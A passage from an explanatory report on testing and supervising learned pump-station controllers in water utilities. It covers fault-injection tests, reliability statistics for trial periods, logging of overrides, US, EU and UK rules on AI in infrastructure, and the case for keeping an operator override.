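Mistakes in simulation are harmless, but the simulator must be tested too. Wen and colleagues warn that simplified hydraulic models often deviate significantly from real systems. In the Autodesk study by Patel and colleagues, errors in the simulated tank levels accumulated over each 24-hour run. Donâncio and colleagues had hydraulic specialists validate their simulator.

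The pass mark should be a maximum number of violations, because a controller can achieve a large percentage improvement and still cause many of them. In Patel and colleagues' tests, one controller cut violations by 87% but still caused 1,192 in 330 simulated days.

Hourly simulation leaves out surge, so engineers need a separate surge model to set the PLC's limits on flow changes. They can then test those limits by connecting the real PLC to a simulated station, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. *ICS-SimLab* (2025) describes a wastewater rig of this kind, built around a Siemens PLC and operator panel. The connection itself can introduce errors. The nuclear-plant simulator in *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) must be timed so that outcomes are identical whether the simulator or the real PLC runs a function. A utility can check this by simulating an ordinary day both ways before it injects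 any faults.

### From shadow operation to supervised control

In shadow operation, the controller proposes actions based on live readings, but the pumps keep following the old rule. This tests the data links and forecasts, but it can't show what effects the proposed actions would have.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem at two large facilities. The records came from conventional controls that had repeated many of the same actions, so the model's predictions often depended only on the state and not on the actions. The predictions still looked good on the old data. The team exposed the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected.

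At the example station, an hour with both pumps on should leave the tank 1.44 m higher than an hour with both off, whatever the demand. A model that predicts a difference of 0.2 m has not learned the pumps' effect on the tank level, even if it forecasts ordinary days well.

Advisory use provides some of the missing evidence, because operators may carry out proposals that the level rule would never produce. Melbourne Water deliberately collects such evidence at the station that feeds its Winneke treatment plant. According to the Australian Water Association's *How a major water provider used AI to cut pump-station energy costs*, the software has a training mode in which operators try unusual pump combinations, and a separate mode in which it acts without human intervention.

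Supervised control should begin at the time of day when operators would have the most time to correct a mistake. If the example tank is at 5.5 m at 10:00, it would take 6.4 hours to empty with both pumps off and 4.3 hours to overflow with both on. The last stage has to include peak demand and the night, which these first hours leave out.

Autodesk phases in its software's setpoints. *Revolutionizing Water Management* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the product builds a baseline schedule from historical data and predefined rules. The learned controller supplies setpoints for only part of the next 24 hours. The product then compares the combined schedule with the baseline and recommends the better one.

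Ending a trial at a set time restricts the controller's influence, but its effects may continue afterwards. In simulations, Patel and colleagues found that using learned setpoints only while a tank was outside its limits sometimes caused new violations later. Choosing the end time more carefully helped. Also starting the controller earlier improved results while it ran but made them worse afterwards. The results of a trial that ends at 16:00 should therefore include what happens to the tank that evening.

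The water-modelling company DHI recommends starting with one part of the network before moving on to others, which also limits the harm from an error that several stations share.

The supervised period is also the time to measure savings. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the old rules for three months at each site, discarded data from the two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. They measured energy savings of 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. At a pump station, each controller should also start its day with the tank at the same level, because the water left from one day affects how much pumping the next day needs.

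### Faults to inject

Staff should test every fault in the table on the hardware rig first. They can then repeat the safer ones, such as a frozen reading or a lost link, on site. Cutting the power at full flow could break the water column in the main, so that test should stay on the rig.

| Fault | Expected response | Counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Level reading freezes at 5 m while both pumps fill the tank at night | An alarm within about 10 minutes; control moves to a second sensor or a timetable | The true level passes 7.6 m, or the fallback uses the frozen reading |
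| Level reading drifts down by 2 cm a day | Comparison with the pressure gauge on the main raises an alarm after about 25 days | The error passes 0.6 m without an alarm |
| Telemetry link fails | The PLC switches to the level rule within 20 minutes | Old commands continue, or the controller takes over again when the link returns |
| Power fails | Alarms run on batteries; when power returns, the pumps restart one at a time | Both pumps restart together, or nobody receives the alarm |
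| Duty pump fails to start | The standby pump starts within a minute, and the controller revises its plan | The plan still relies on the failed pump |
| Main bursts between the pumps and the tank | An alarm sounds, and the pumps slow and stop | The controller adds pumping to make up for the falling tank level |
| A fire adds 60 L/s to peak demand | Both pumps keep running, and cost-saving stops | A pump stays off to save money |
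| The demand forecast stays at 120 L/s when real demand is 200 L/s | The checker starts the pumps at 4.44 m | The level falls below 3 m, or the checker uses the same forecast |
| The operator stops the controller halfway through a change of pumps | The fallback completes or reverses the change | Both pumps stay off when the tank needs water, or an old command runs later |

The burst and the fire need separate tests because they require opposite actions. A burst on the main to the tank can be detected because water leaves the pumps but never reaches the tank. A burst beyond the tank can look exactly like a fire, so the safe response is to keep pumping and call a person.

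Melbourne Water's station already handles two of the listed faults in this way. Riding, who leads the utility's automation delivery team, writes that the software continually increases a counter. If the counter stops increasing, the PLC raises an alarm and returns the station to normal automatic control. If a pump fails, the PLC shuts it down and the software selects the next most efficient one.

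The utility reports that the station has used about 20% less power since the installation in early 2018. But its operators still set the flow, so the software has less freedom than the controller at the example station.

Some tests should combine faults, such as a power cut and a lost telemetry link. The rig's clock should also run through 29 February and the nights when clocks change, since a tariff schedule could go wrong on those dates.

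### What six months without trouble proves

Suppose the example station completes six months without a dangerous event. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × time). This falls to 5% when the rate multiplied by the time is about 3, so the 95% upper limit is:

upper limit on the yearly rate = 3 ÷ years without an event

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this calculation, the rule of three, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After six months without an event, the length of a demonstration in Wisconsin's rules, the limit is 3 ÷ 0.5, or six events a year. Showing that the rate is below one event in ten years takes 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30 station-years without an event.

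The true rate may be far below the limit, but a clean trial is weak evidence of that. The earlier calculation of protective layers used a rate of one dangerous error every two years. A controller with that error rate would pass a six-month trial 78% of the time.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that, for an observer with no other information, software has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After six months without failure, the chance of ten more years is about 5%. Testing also tends to find frequent faults before rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

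Utilities usually have information beyond the trial itself. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that deliberately cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that an estimate should include all the available evidence. Suppose similar stations have had one dangerous event in two station-years. Adding a six-month trial with no such events gives one event in 2.5 station-years, so the estimated rate falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4 a year.

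Testers can gather evidence about protective software faster because it acts only on demand. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces guidance from IEC 61508 on software that already exists. At 95% confidence, SIL 1 requires 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years, if the software works continuously, but only 300 failure-free demands if it works on demand. A rig could send the checker 300 dangerous commands in days, but the result would be useful only if those commands resembled the ones the station will face.

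### Why 30 stations for one year are weaker evidence

Thirty stations that run the same model for a year also add up to 30 station-years, but they share the software and probably the weather. Suppose the model has a flaw that causes one dangerous event at every station in a year with a severe heatwave, and one year in five has such a heatwave. The average rate is then 0.2 events per station-year, twice the target.

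If the events were independent, 30 station-years would pass without one by luck only 0.25% of the time. But a severe heatwave affects all the stations in the region at once, so the whole fleet would have a clean year whenever there was no severe heatwave, which is 80% of the time. Adding more stations in the same region would not change that figure.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analyse how dependence between test results affects reliability assessments of software that acts on demand. Suppose the software fails on 1% of demands. If failures are independent, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. In the extreme case of their model, every failure after the first demand follows another failure, and the chance is 99%. They conclude that assuming independence can make an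 assessment extremely optimistic.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software reliability, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when they recur. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs without failure for 35,040 hours, and fails the next day. Littlewood and Strigini accept that software failures come from design faults, but treat the timing of those failures as uncertain. Both arguments are reasons for a utility to run a longer trial under more varied conditions rather than simply add stations.

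The 30 stations still provide good evidence about local problems, such as pump failures, but the utility has only one year of evidence about flaws that depend on the year's weather.

### What to log

The log should record each proposal, the action the pumps carried out, every checker intervention and every override. Each entry should also include the time, the readings and forecast the controller used, and the model version. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines.

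On the earlier evening with expensive electricity, the log would show a proposal to keep both pumps off at 17:00 and a checker intervention at 18:05. A log of only the executed actions would show both pumps starting in time, which looks like good control.

Staff should count overrides per 100 hours of learned control, since the monthly total will rise with running hours alone. If checker interventions and forecast errors rise with the overrides, the model probably no longer fits the station. If only one shift overrides more often, its operators may need training, or they may have noticed something the others missed. Repeated overrides before football matches suggest that the controller lacks information about the matches.

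A station that averages two overrides a month will have five or more by chance in about one month in 19. One such month is enough reason to read why the operators intervened, and two in a row are enough reason to return the station to advisory mode.

### When to test again or withdraw the controller

A change to the station can invalidate old tests even if the software stays the same.

| Change | Effect at the example station | Restart from |
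|---|---|---|
| Model update | Any decision may change | Offline simulation |
| New pumps that deliver 240 L/s together | A sudden stop changes the head by up to 95 m instead of 79 m, and 15 more minutes of pumping at 7.6 m could overfill the tank | Surge modelling, after updating the simulator |
| Rezoning that raises peak demand to 240 L/s | The checker's start level rises from 4.44 m to 4.73 m | Offline simulation |
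| Evening electricity price rises from $0.30 to $0.60 | With a $50 penalty, the controller stops pumping in the peak and drains the tank | Offline simulation |

Some models update automatically. DHI's software can recalibrate its models from a fixed number of recent days, and Luo and colleagues retrained theirs daily. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of failure-free hours after any software change unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. Without that justification, a controller that retrains every night never accumulates more than a day of failure-free hours. The utility can freeze the model between planned updates so that the count continues.

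The pump controller also needs checking after a technician recalibrates a sensor. Luo and colleagues found that their controller had learned to correct for some miscalibrated sensors. A pump controller that did the same might keep applying the correction after the sensor was fixed.

CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for a return to non-AI control. At the example station, a single dangerous event or ignored stop command should trigger an immediate switch to the level rule. The controller should then repeat the tests from the stage that could have revealed the fault, and its clean record should restart from zero, because Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one.

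## Laws, standards and official guidance

The law may prohibit a learned controller at one station and allow it without permission at another, even if the controller has passed every test. Utilities must follow statutes and state regulations. Design standards guide engineers and the officials who review their plans, but they are binding only where a state adopts them or a contract includes them. Official guidance is advice that a utility may decline. Few of these documents mention learned control of pumps, so whoever approves the station usually has to work out how an older or broader rule applies.

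### The Ten States Standards

A board of public health officials from ten US states and the province of Ontario maintains a widely used American design standard for waterworks. According to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*, "shall" and "must" mark settled practice or a safeguard needed to protect public health. "Should" marks a recommendation, and the reviewing authority considers departures from it case by case. States adjust the standards to their own laws, and some states outside the region also use them. A utility needs the version its state applies, which may differ from the board's latest edition.

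The board also says a state may accept newer equipment if the developer shows thorough testing at comparable full-scale installations or satisfactory results from a pilot plant. The owner can instead obtain a performance bond or similar financial protection against failure.

A vendor of predictive control could cite the Dutch installations as comparable experience. A reinforcement-learning controller tested only in simulation would need a pilot. The bond is a poor basis for approving unsupervised operation, because it would repay the utility for a failed purchase but would not help customers who lost their water.

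### Treatment plants and pump stations

Section NR 810.21 of the Wisconsin Administrative Code lets a treatment plant run unattended if its storage gives staff time to respond. If the plant treats acute contaminants, which can make people ill after brief exposure, the utility must also provide a manual override, daily visits and standby operators. Surface-water systems must complete a six-month demonstration.

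This section applies to treatment plants, so it would not automatically cover the example station, which only lifts water that a plant has already treated. A cautious utility might still set similar conditions for a pump station. The same chapter has separate sections on pressure in the distribution system and on approval of operational changes. Before installing a learned controller, a Wisconsin utility should ask the state whether that counts as an operational change.

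The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically as long as a person restarts it. It exempts plants that treat only groundwater in processes protected from contamination. If someone confused the two kinds of site and applied the manual-restart rule to the example station, even the station's ordinary level rule would be illegal, because it restarts the pumps twice a day without anyone's help.

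A different Illinois rule requires an automatic pump station to signal when it is out of service, but the Pollution Control Board does not define "out of service" there. A signal triggered only by equipment faults might satisfy the rule without going off when a learned controller left working pumps idle, so the utility would also need an alarm based on the hours of water left.

Some pumps also affect water treatment. At Richmond, for example, the treatment plant flooded when its main pumps stopped. Many Dutch predictive controllers also set how much water a plant produces. If one learned controller commands both the pumps and the flow through treatment, the utility should assume the treatment rules apply to part of its work until the state confirms otherwise.

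### Certified operators

Staffing rules can restrict unsupervised operation even where equipment rules do not mention it. Wisconsin's chapter requires a certified operator. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1999 guidelines for state certification programmes call for a certified operator to be in charge of each water system and for one to be available on every shift. They also call for certification of staff whose process control decisions affect public health.

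An available operator does not have to be at the station, so a certified on-call worker might be enough for the example station. A learned controller cannot hold a certificate, so the utility should name the certified operator who is responsible for its commands. The utility should also confirm with the state that this person may be responsible for several stations at once.

### Montana's 2025 law

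As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required owners of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to return it to human control. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the Act.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system that controls a critical facility, wholly or partly | Only "critical" AI, which makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision" |
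| Override | Ability to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Fallback | A tested plan, reviewed every year, for running without the AI | No requirement |
| Risk policy | Must include the fallback plan | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework; due after deployment |

Pump stations are critical facilities under the Act, which uses a list from the state's trespass law that expressly names them (Montana Code Annotated, *Definitions*, 2025). It is less clear whether a pump controller is "critical" AI, because the Act's own *Definitions* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) do not define "consequential decision" and exclude systems intended for "a narrow procedural task". A decision that empties a town's tank is consequential in the ordinary sense, but a utility might argue that starting and stopping pumps is a narrow procedural task.

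Even if the Act applies, it requires little. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) lets the utility choose among recognised frameworks for its required policy, including the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also lists "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently an error for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The policy is due only after deployment, so a station could start running unsupervised without one.

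The Act may even make it harder for a Montana regulator to require an override at a privately owned utility, because government restrictions on the private use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed a return to human control as one such interest. The final list, which is not exhaustive, mentions only the risk policy.

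### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including that they allow human oversight. Point 2 of Annex III includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, so a learned controller at a pump station is high-risk only if it is a safety component.

The Act as adopted in 2024 defined a safety component as one that either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. A learned controller that only schedules pumps to save money has no safety function, but a bad command from it could break a main. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, supports a narrower reading for infrastructure. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to work, such as water-pressure monitoring.

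The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the part on infrastructure, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system is high-risk only if it directly protects physical integrity, for example by detecting danger, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost.

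Under the draft, a controller is high-risk only if a member state has also designated the utility that owns it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a large city's utility and outside Annex III at a small one. Utilities need not tell suppliers whether they have been designated, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in the purchasing documents.

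### Testing a pump scheduler against the draft

Two of the draft's examples resemble pump station control. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Critical Infrastructure*, classes an AI pressure sensor in a water-monitoring system as high-risk. It excludes from that category AI that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because separate systems handle the core safety functions.

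The learned controller at the example station looks more like the grid optimiser when all its protective layers are in place. The controller's purpose is to buy cheaper electricity, while the PLC limits, the checker and the float switches protect the main and the tank. If the controller stops, the station can run on the level rule.

The grid example is not an exact match, however, because that system only forecasts demand, whereas a pump scheduler in closed-loop control acts on its forecast. The draft's traffic examples suggest that this difference matters, since a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. A pump controller also triggers physical changes, but its supporters can argue that adjusting traffic lights itself keeps vehicles apart, whereas scheduling pumping for hours when electricity is cheap does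 not protect anyone.

The table applies the draft to several versions of the example station, assuming the utility is a critical entity. The classifications are inferences from the draft's tests and examples, not rulings.

| Role of the learned software | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends pumping hours to an operator | Not high-risk | It only advises on cost |
| Commands the pumps, with independent protection | Probably not high-risk | Other equipment performs the safety functions |
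| Commands the pumps and is the only safeguard against an empty tank | Arguably high-risk | It has taken on a protective function |
| Estimates pressure and stops the pumps when it falls too low | High-risk | It closely resembles the pressure sensor |
| Checks whether the float switch still works | Probably high-risk | It supervises a safety device |

The direct-pumped zone is the hardest case to classify. A learned controller there protects health directly by maintaining enough pressure to keep groundwater out, which suggests that it is a safety component. But Recital 55 describes safety components as unnecessary for normal functioning, and the zone cannot work without some form of pressure control. A utility with such a zone should get legal advice or avoid the question by leaving pressure protection to conventional equipment.

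Protective devices can therefore take a pump scheduler out of the Act's oversight duty, but only if they work independently of the scheduler. If the float switch depends on the same PLC and level reading as the scheduler, the station is less comparable to the grid example. The utility should keep a diagram of the safety functions with its classification decision, and review both whenever it removes a protective device or gives the software a new task.

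The draft's examples are also hard to reconcile. One treats AI that finds anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports critical decisions, while another excludes such AI if a human operator is meant to check its findings. A learned fault detector at a pump station could plausibly fit either description.

### What Article 14 would require

If the controller is classed as high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state.

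At the example station, switching the pumps to the level rule would usually meet that last requirement, but stopping both pumps when the tank was low would not.

Article 14 does not expressly require someone to watch the screen constantly. On-call oversight might be effective where there is a large tank and an early alarm. It would be hard to defend in the direct-pumped zone, where the hypothetical pressure vessel holds 50 seconds of water at peak demand.

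Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a utility that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night operator who needs a manager's permission to override the controller may lack that authority, even if the stop button works.

### When the EU duties begin

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A European Parliament summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products under EU safety legislation.

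Suppose a private utility in the EU starts using a high-risk pump controller in March 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, the EU AI Act's duties would not apply unless the system's design later changed significantly. Giving the software control of an emergency shutdown might count as a significant change, but routine retraining is harder to classify. A public authority using the same system would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so publicly owned utilities need to find out whether they count as public authorities.

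The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* links this change to a new Article 6(1a), which applies from 2 August 2028. The article's number and date suggest it concerns AI in regulated products, so a utility should not assume it also narrows Annex III.

The Commission appears not to have published the final version of its guidelines by early October 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes them as a draft with no formal timetable for adoption. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

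Secure Privacy also expects regulators to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a utility that departs from it should keep a written explanation. A utility that relies on the grid example should recheck its decision when the final text appears.

### The nine-agency guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight other agencies addresses operator override more directly than any of the US state rules described here. It imposes no legal duties, and its disclaimer describes any action under it as voluntary. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, but owners can also apply it to statistical models and conventional automation.

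Its advice is to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, not to ban it. The agencies cite safety and communication delays. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the system's state to bring in a person. At the example station, a disagreement between the level sensor and the pressure gauge could trigger a call to an operator and switch the pumps to a fallback that does not use the level sensor. This would keep a person involved when conditions become unusual, but an unexpected failure that neither instrument registered could still go unnoticed.

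The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. The example station has both, through the level rule and the Hand switch. The incident response plan should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, so that a worker does not have to work this out during an outage.

The agencies are firmer about language models, advising that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because they can invent plausible but false information. This advice does not rule out a design like WaterAdmin, in which a language model only estimates demand. But if the checker used that estimate to decide how much water to keep in reserve, the language model would influence a safety decision.

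The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back into the control network. This suits advisory mode, because an operator can read the AI's recommendation and enter the command. It conflicts with closed-loop control from the cloud, because a remote controller that changes the pumps every 15 minutes needs a route for its commands. Running the controller on site would avoid the permanent inbound connection, and the agencies advise buyers to ask whether a vendor's product can work this way.

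They also recommend contracts that let the operator disable AI features and require the vendor to report signs that its AI may act inappropriately. Before buying anything, owners should consider whether established technology would meet the same need. At the example station, filling the tank on a timetable before each peak might achieve some of the savings without a learned controller.

The guidance is voluntary but may still influence decisions. It recommends the NIST framework, which Montana's law also names, and an investigator could ask why a utility ignored advice from its country's national security agencies.

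### The position in the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act does not govern pump stations in Great Britain, and the UK has no equivalent of Annex III. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the nine-agency guidance, so British utilities have the same advice on human control and fallback. The guidance also refers them to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which covers security but not the hydraulic effects of a wrong command.

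In England and Wales, the Water Industry Act 1991 generally requires water companies to keep domestic supplies constantly available, at enough pressure to reach the top storey of buildings. This duty applies however a company controls its pumps. A company could therefore be in breach if an unsupervised controller leaves customers without water, even if it has no AI-specific duty to keep an override.

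## The arguments for and against keeping the override

The law rarely requires an operator override at a pump station, so each utility has to decide whether to keep one. The case for keeping it rests on five premises:

1. A learned controller will sometimes meet conditions it was not built for.
2. Fixed limits do not prevent all the harm it could then do.
3. Operators know some things that the sensors do not measure.
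4. Operators often have enough time to act.
5. Keeping manual control costs less than the losses it prevents.

The argument for keeping the override depends on all five premises. An override would add little at a station where interlocks covered every hazard, or where nobody could ever reach the controls in time.

### Unfamiliar conditions and incomplete limits

Growing demand, worn pumps and frozen sensors can all take a controller outside its training data. So can an altered PLC program, if the controller has trained only with PLCs running their proper programs. In the July 2026 attacks on US water systems, at least one organisation discovered altered PLC programs after noticing differences in the logic at several sites, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). More training can reduce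 the number of surprises, but a trouble-free six-month trial is weak evidence about conditions that arise once in several years.

Fixed limits have gaps too, and sometimes a protective action causes the damage. When the computer that controls the water tower in Golden Valley, Minnesota, stopped communicating, valves closed automatically and cut their sites off from the rest of the system, according to FOX 9's *Twin Cities boil water advisory caused by technical failure, low pressure*. Closing a valve is sensible if the site behind it is leaking, but harmful if the rest of the system depends on that site for pressure.

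The override lets operators deal with a problem before engineers have written a better rule for those valves. An advocate of full automation can answer that engineers could write that rule, but they can do so only after someone has thought of the problem, often because it has already occurred.

### What operators know, and when they can use it

An operator can prepare for a planned shutdown that the station's sensors cannot detect in advance. Suppose a contractor will shut the main at the example station from 06:00 to 10:00. Customers will draw 2,592 m³ during the shutdown, which will lower the tank level by 5.2 m. Under the level rule, the tank would hold 4.7 m at 06:00 and be empty by about 09:40. An operator who has seen the work order can override the rule and fill the tank to 7 m beforehand, which would leave 1.8 m when the main reopens.

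But a utility could also send its work orders to the software, just as WaterAdmin gives a language model descriptions of local events. The operator's advantage will shrink as software receives more of the same information. It will probably last longest for things that people find by going to look, such as a wet patch above the main or a valve left half shut.

Operators can also know less than they think. At Poznań, they had kept the pressure much higher than necessary because they had few measurements from the rest of the network. Operators do sometimes know particular facts that the controller does not, but this does not make them better judges of ordinary pumping.

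Whether staff have time to act depends on the station. With a half-full tank and average demand, staff at the example station have 4.6 hours. In the direct-pumped version, they have 50 seconds at peak demand, so an override cannot prevent the first loss of pressure. It can still shorten the outage, but that is a smaller benefit than supporters of the override usually claim.

### What manual control is worth

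The US Water Alliance estimates that a one-day interruption of water service across the United States could put $43.5 billion of economic activity at risk, according to Help Net Security's *It's time to sound the alarm on water sector cybersecurity* (2025). That is about $128 per person for a population of about 340 million. At that rate, if the example station serves 35,000 people (an invented figure), one day without water would put about $4.5 million at risk.

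Much of that activity would move to another day, and a local outage is easier to relieve than a national one. Suppose the true loss is a tenth as large, or $450,000, and the override costs $10,000 a year in drills, maintenance and a share of the on-call roster. The override would then pay for itself if it prevented one day-long outage every 45 years.

The override's $10,000 cost is more than the $1,700 to $7,300 a year that the learned controller might save the station at the rates in the Dutch trial. This does not count against the override, because a station under the level rule also needs a Hand switch and someone to call. Only the costs that the learned controller adds, such as those of a separate stop command and extra drills, should be weighed against its savings. If the savings cannot cover those added costs, the utility should keep the level rule.

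### What manual control achieved during intrusions

Cyberattacks are real tests of manual control because they can remove normal control without warning. In 2023, a group linked to Iran defaced industrial controls at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran* (2026). The controls belonged to a booster station that supplies two townships. The blogger Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand.

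Hammer also describes an intrusion at Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, when a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. This case is a stronger argument for an independent float switch than for an override, because a switch could have stopped the filling without anyone having to notice.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) reports that someone tampered with pressure values at a water facility and degraded service to its community. This is evidence that false values can affect customers, but the alert does not describe how operators restored service, so it does not show whether manual control helped.

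After a ransomware attack disabled SCADA at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026, operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026). The supply to about 80,000 users continued, and water quality did not suffer. Replacing the server took more than two weeks.

The largest test came in July 2026. Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that month, according to a CISA count reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). They disrupted conventional equipment, mostly PLCs, and the results varied by location.

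| Place | What failed | What staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Communications at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations | Disconnected the equipment and worked by hand | No effect on water levels or quality |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automated control | Followed contingency procedures | Water service continued |
| Coweta County, Georgia | Communication with PLCs | Shut down automatic control and worked by hand | Staff kept control of the equipment by hand |
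| Braham, Minnesota | Well and treatment plant | Accounts differ | The water tower supplied the town until the plant restarted |

The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) and a City of Maple Plain press release (2026) are the cities' own accounts. The Coweta account comes from the county's water authority, as reported by WSB-TV.

Reports differ on how workers restored the flow in Braham. NPR reports that they did so within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that they isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. In both accounts, workers had time because the tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, although *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle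 and Tucker, 2026) reports that the city asked residents to minimise their use for a few hours.

A pump station in Clayton County, near Atlanta, failed at about 01:00 on 27 July. Some customers had low pressure or no water until crews restored service at about 04:00, according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*. The utility says only that unauthorised cyber activity may have caused or contributed to the failure, so this is not a confirmed attack.

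WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* concludes that most of the affected utilities kept operating by switching to manual procedures. This probably overstates what manual control achieved, because Minnesota counted a system as "impacted" if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the attack disrupted service. Some of those systems might have kept running without intervention.

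Manual control also did not prevent all the harm. CISA (2026) reports that the activity led to boil-water notices as well as long periods of manual operation. The closest thing to a comparison is the FBI's finding that the damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual control, but the agency gives no figures. It also names other factors, including the PLC's model and function.

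These cases support keeping a way to run the pumps without their usual controls. They are weaker evidence that someone should watch a learned controller all day, since the attackers often caused obvious failures. A controller that slowly drains the tank while every device appears to be working would be harder to notice.

### People watch reliable software badly

One of the oldest objections to human supervision of automation is that people supervise poorly when the automation rarely fails. The learned controller at the example station makes 96 decisions a day. If it makes one dangerous error every two years, the rate in the earlier hypothetical calculation, operators would have to catch one bad decision in about 70,000. If five operators shared the shifts, each would see a dangerous error at that station about once a decade.

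An alarm can direct the operator's attention, but most of its alerts may be false. If it wrongly flagged one good decision in a thousand, it would give a false alarm every ten days, or about 70 for every real error. Many operators would silence it after the fiftieth false alarm.

Operators may also lose skill, because the software handles the routine operation that used to give them practice and leaves them the emergencies. They may trust the display over their own observations. At Taum Sauk, staff had seen the water much higher than expected and knew that the sensor pipes had moved, yet the reservoir was still filled nearly to its rim.

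This objection rules out any plan that relies on a person spotting each bad decision on a screen. It is weaker against an override triggered by a specific alarm, such as one based on the hours of water left. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and routinely test their fallbacks, which is the obvious remedy for lost skill.

If operators at the example station practised by running the pumps themselves one day a month, the utility would lose only about 3% of its savings, or between $56 and $240 a year at the Dutch rates. But an ordinary day's pumping would not teach them to recognise a frozen sensor or a broken main. They need drills with simulated faults for that, and even in a good drill they know to expect a fault.

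### There may not be enough people

Philip Stupak of ISC2, an association for cybersecurity professionals, says in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors. Automation is one reason they can manage with so few. Hammer gives the example of remote connections that let two people run a plant that used to need six. If the technology fails, the plant no longer has the six people it needs to run without it.

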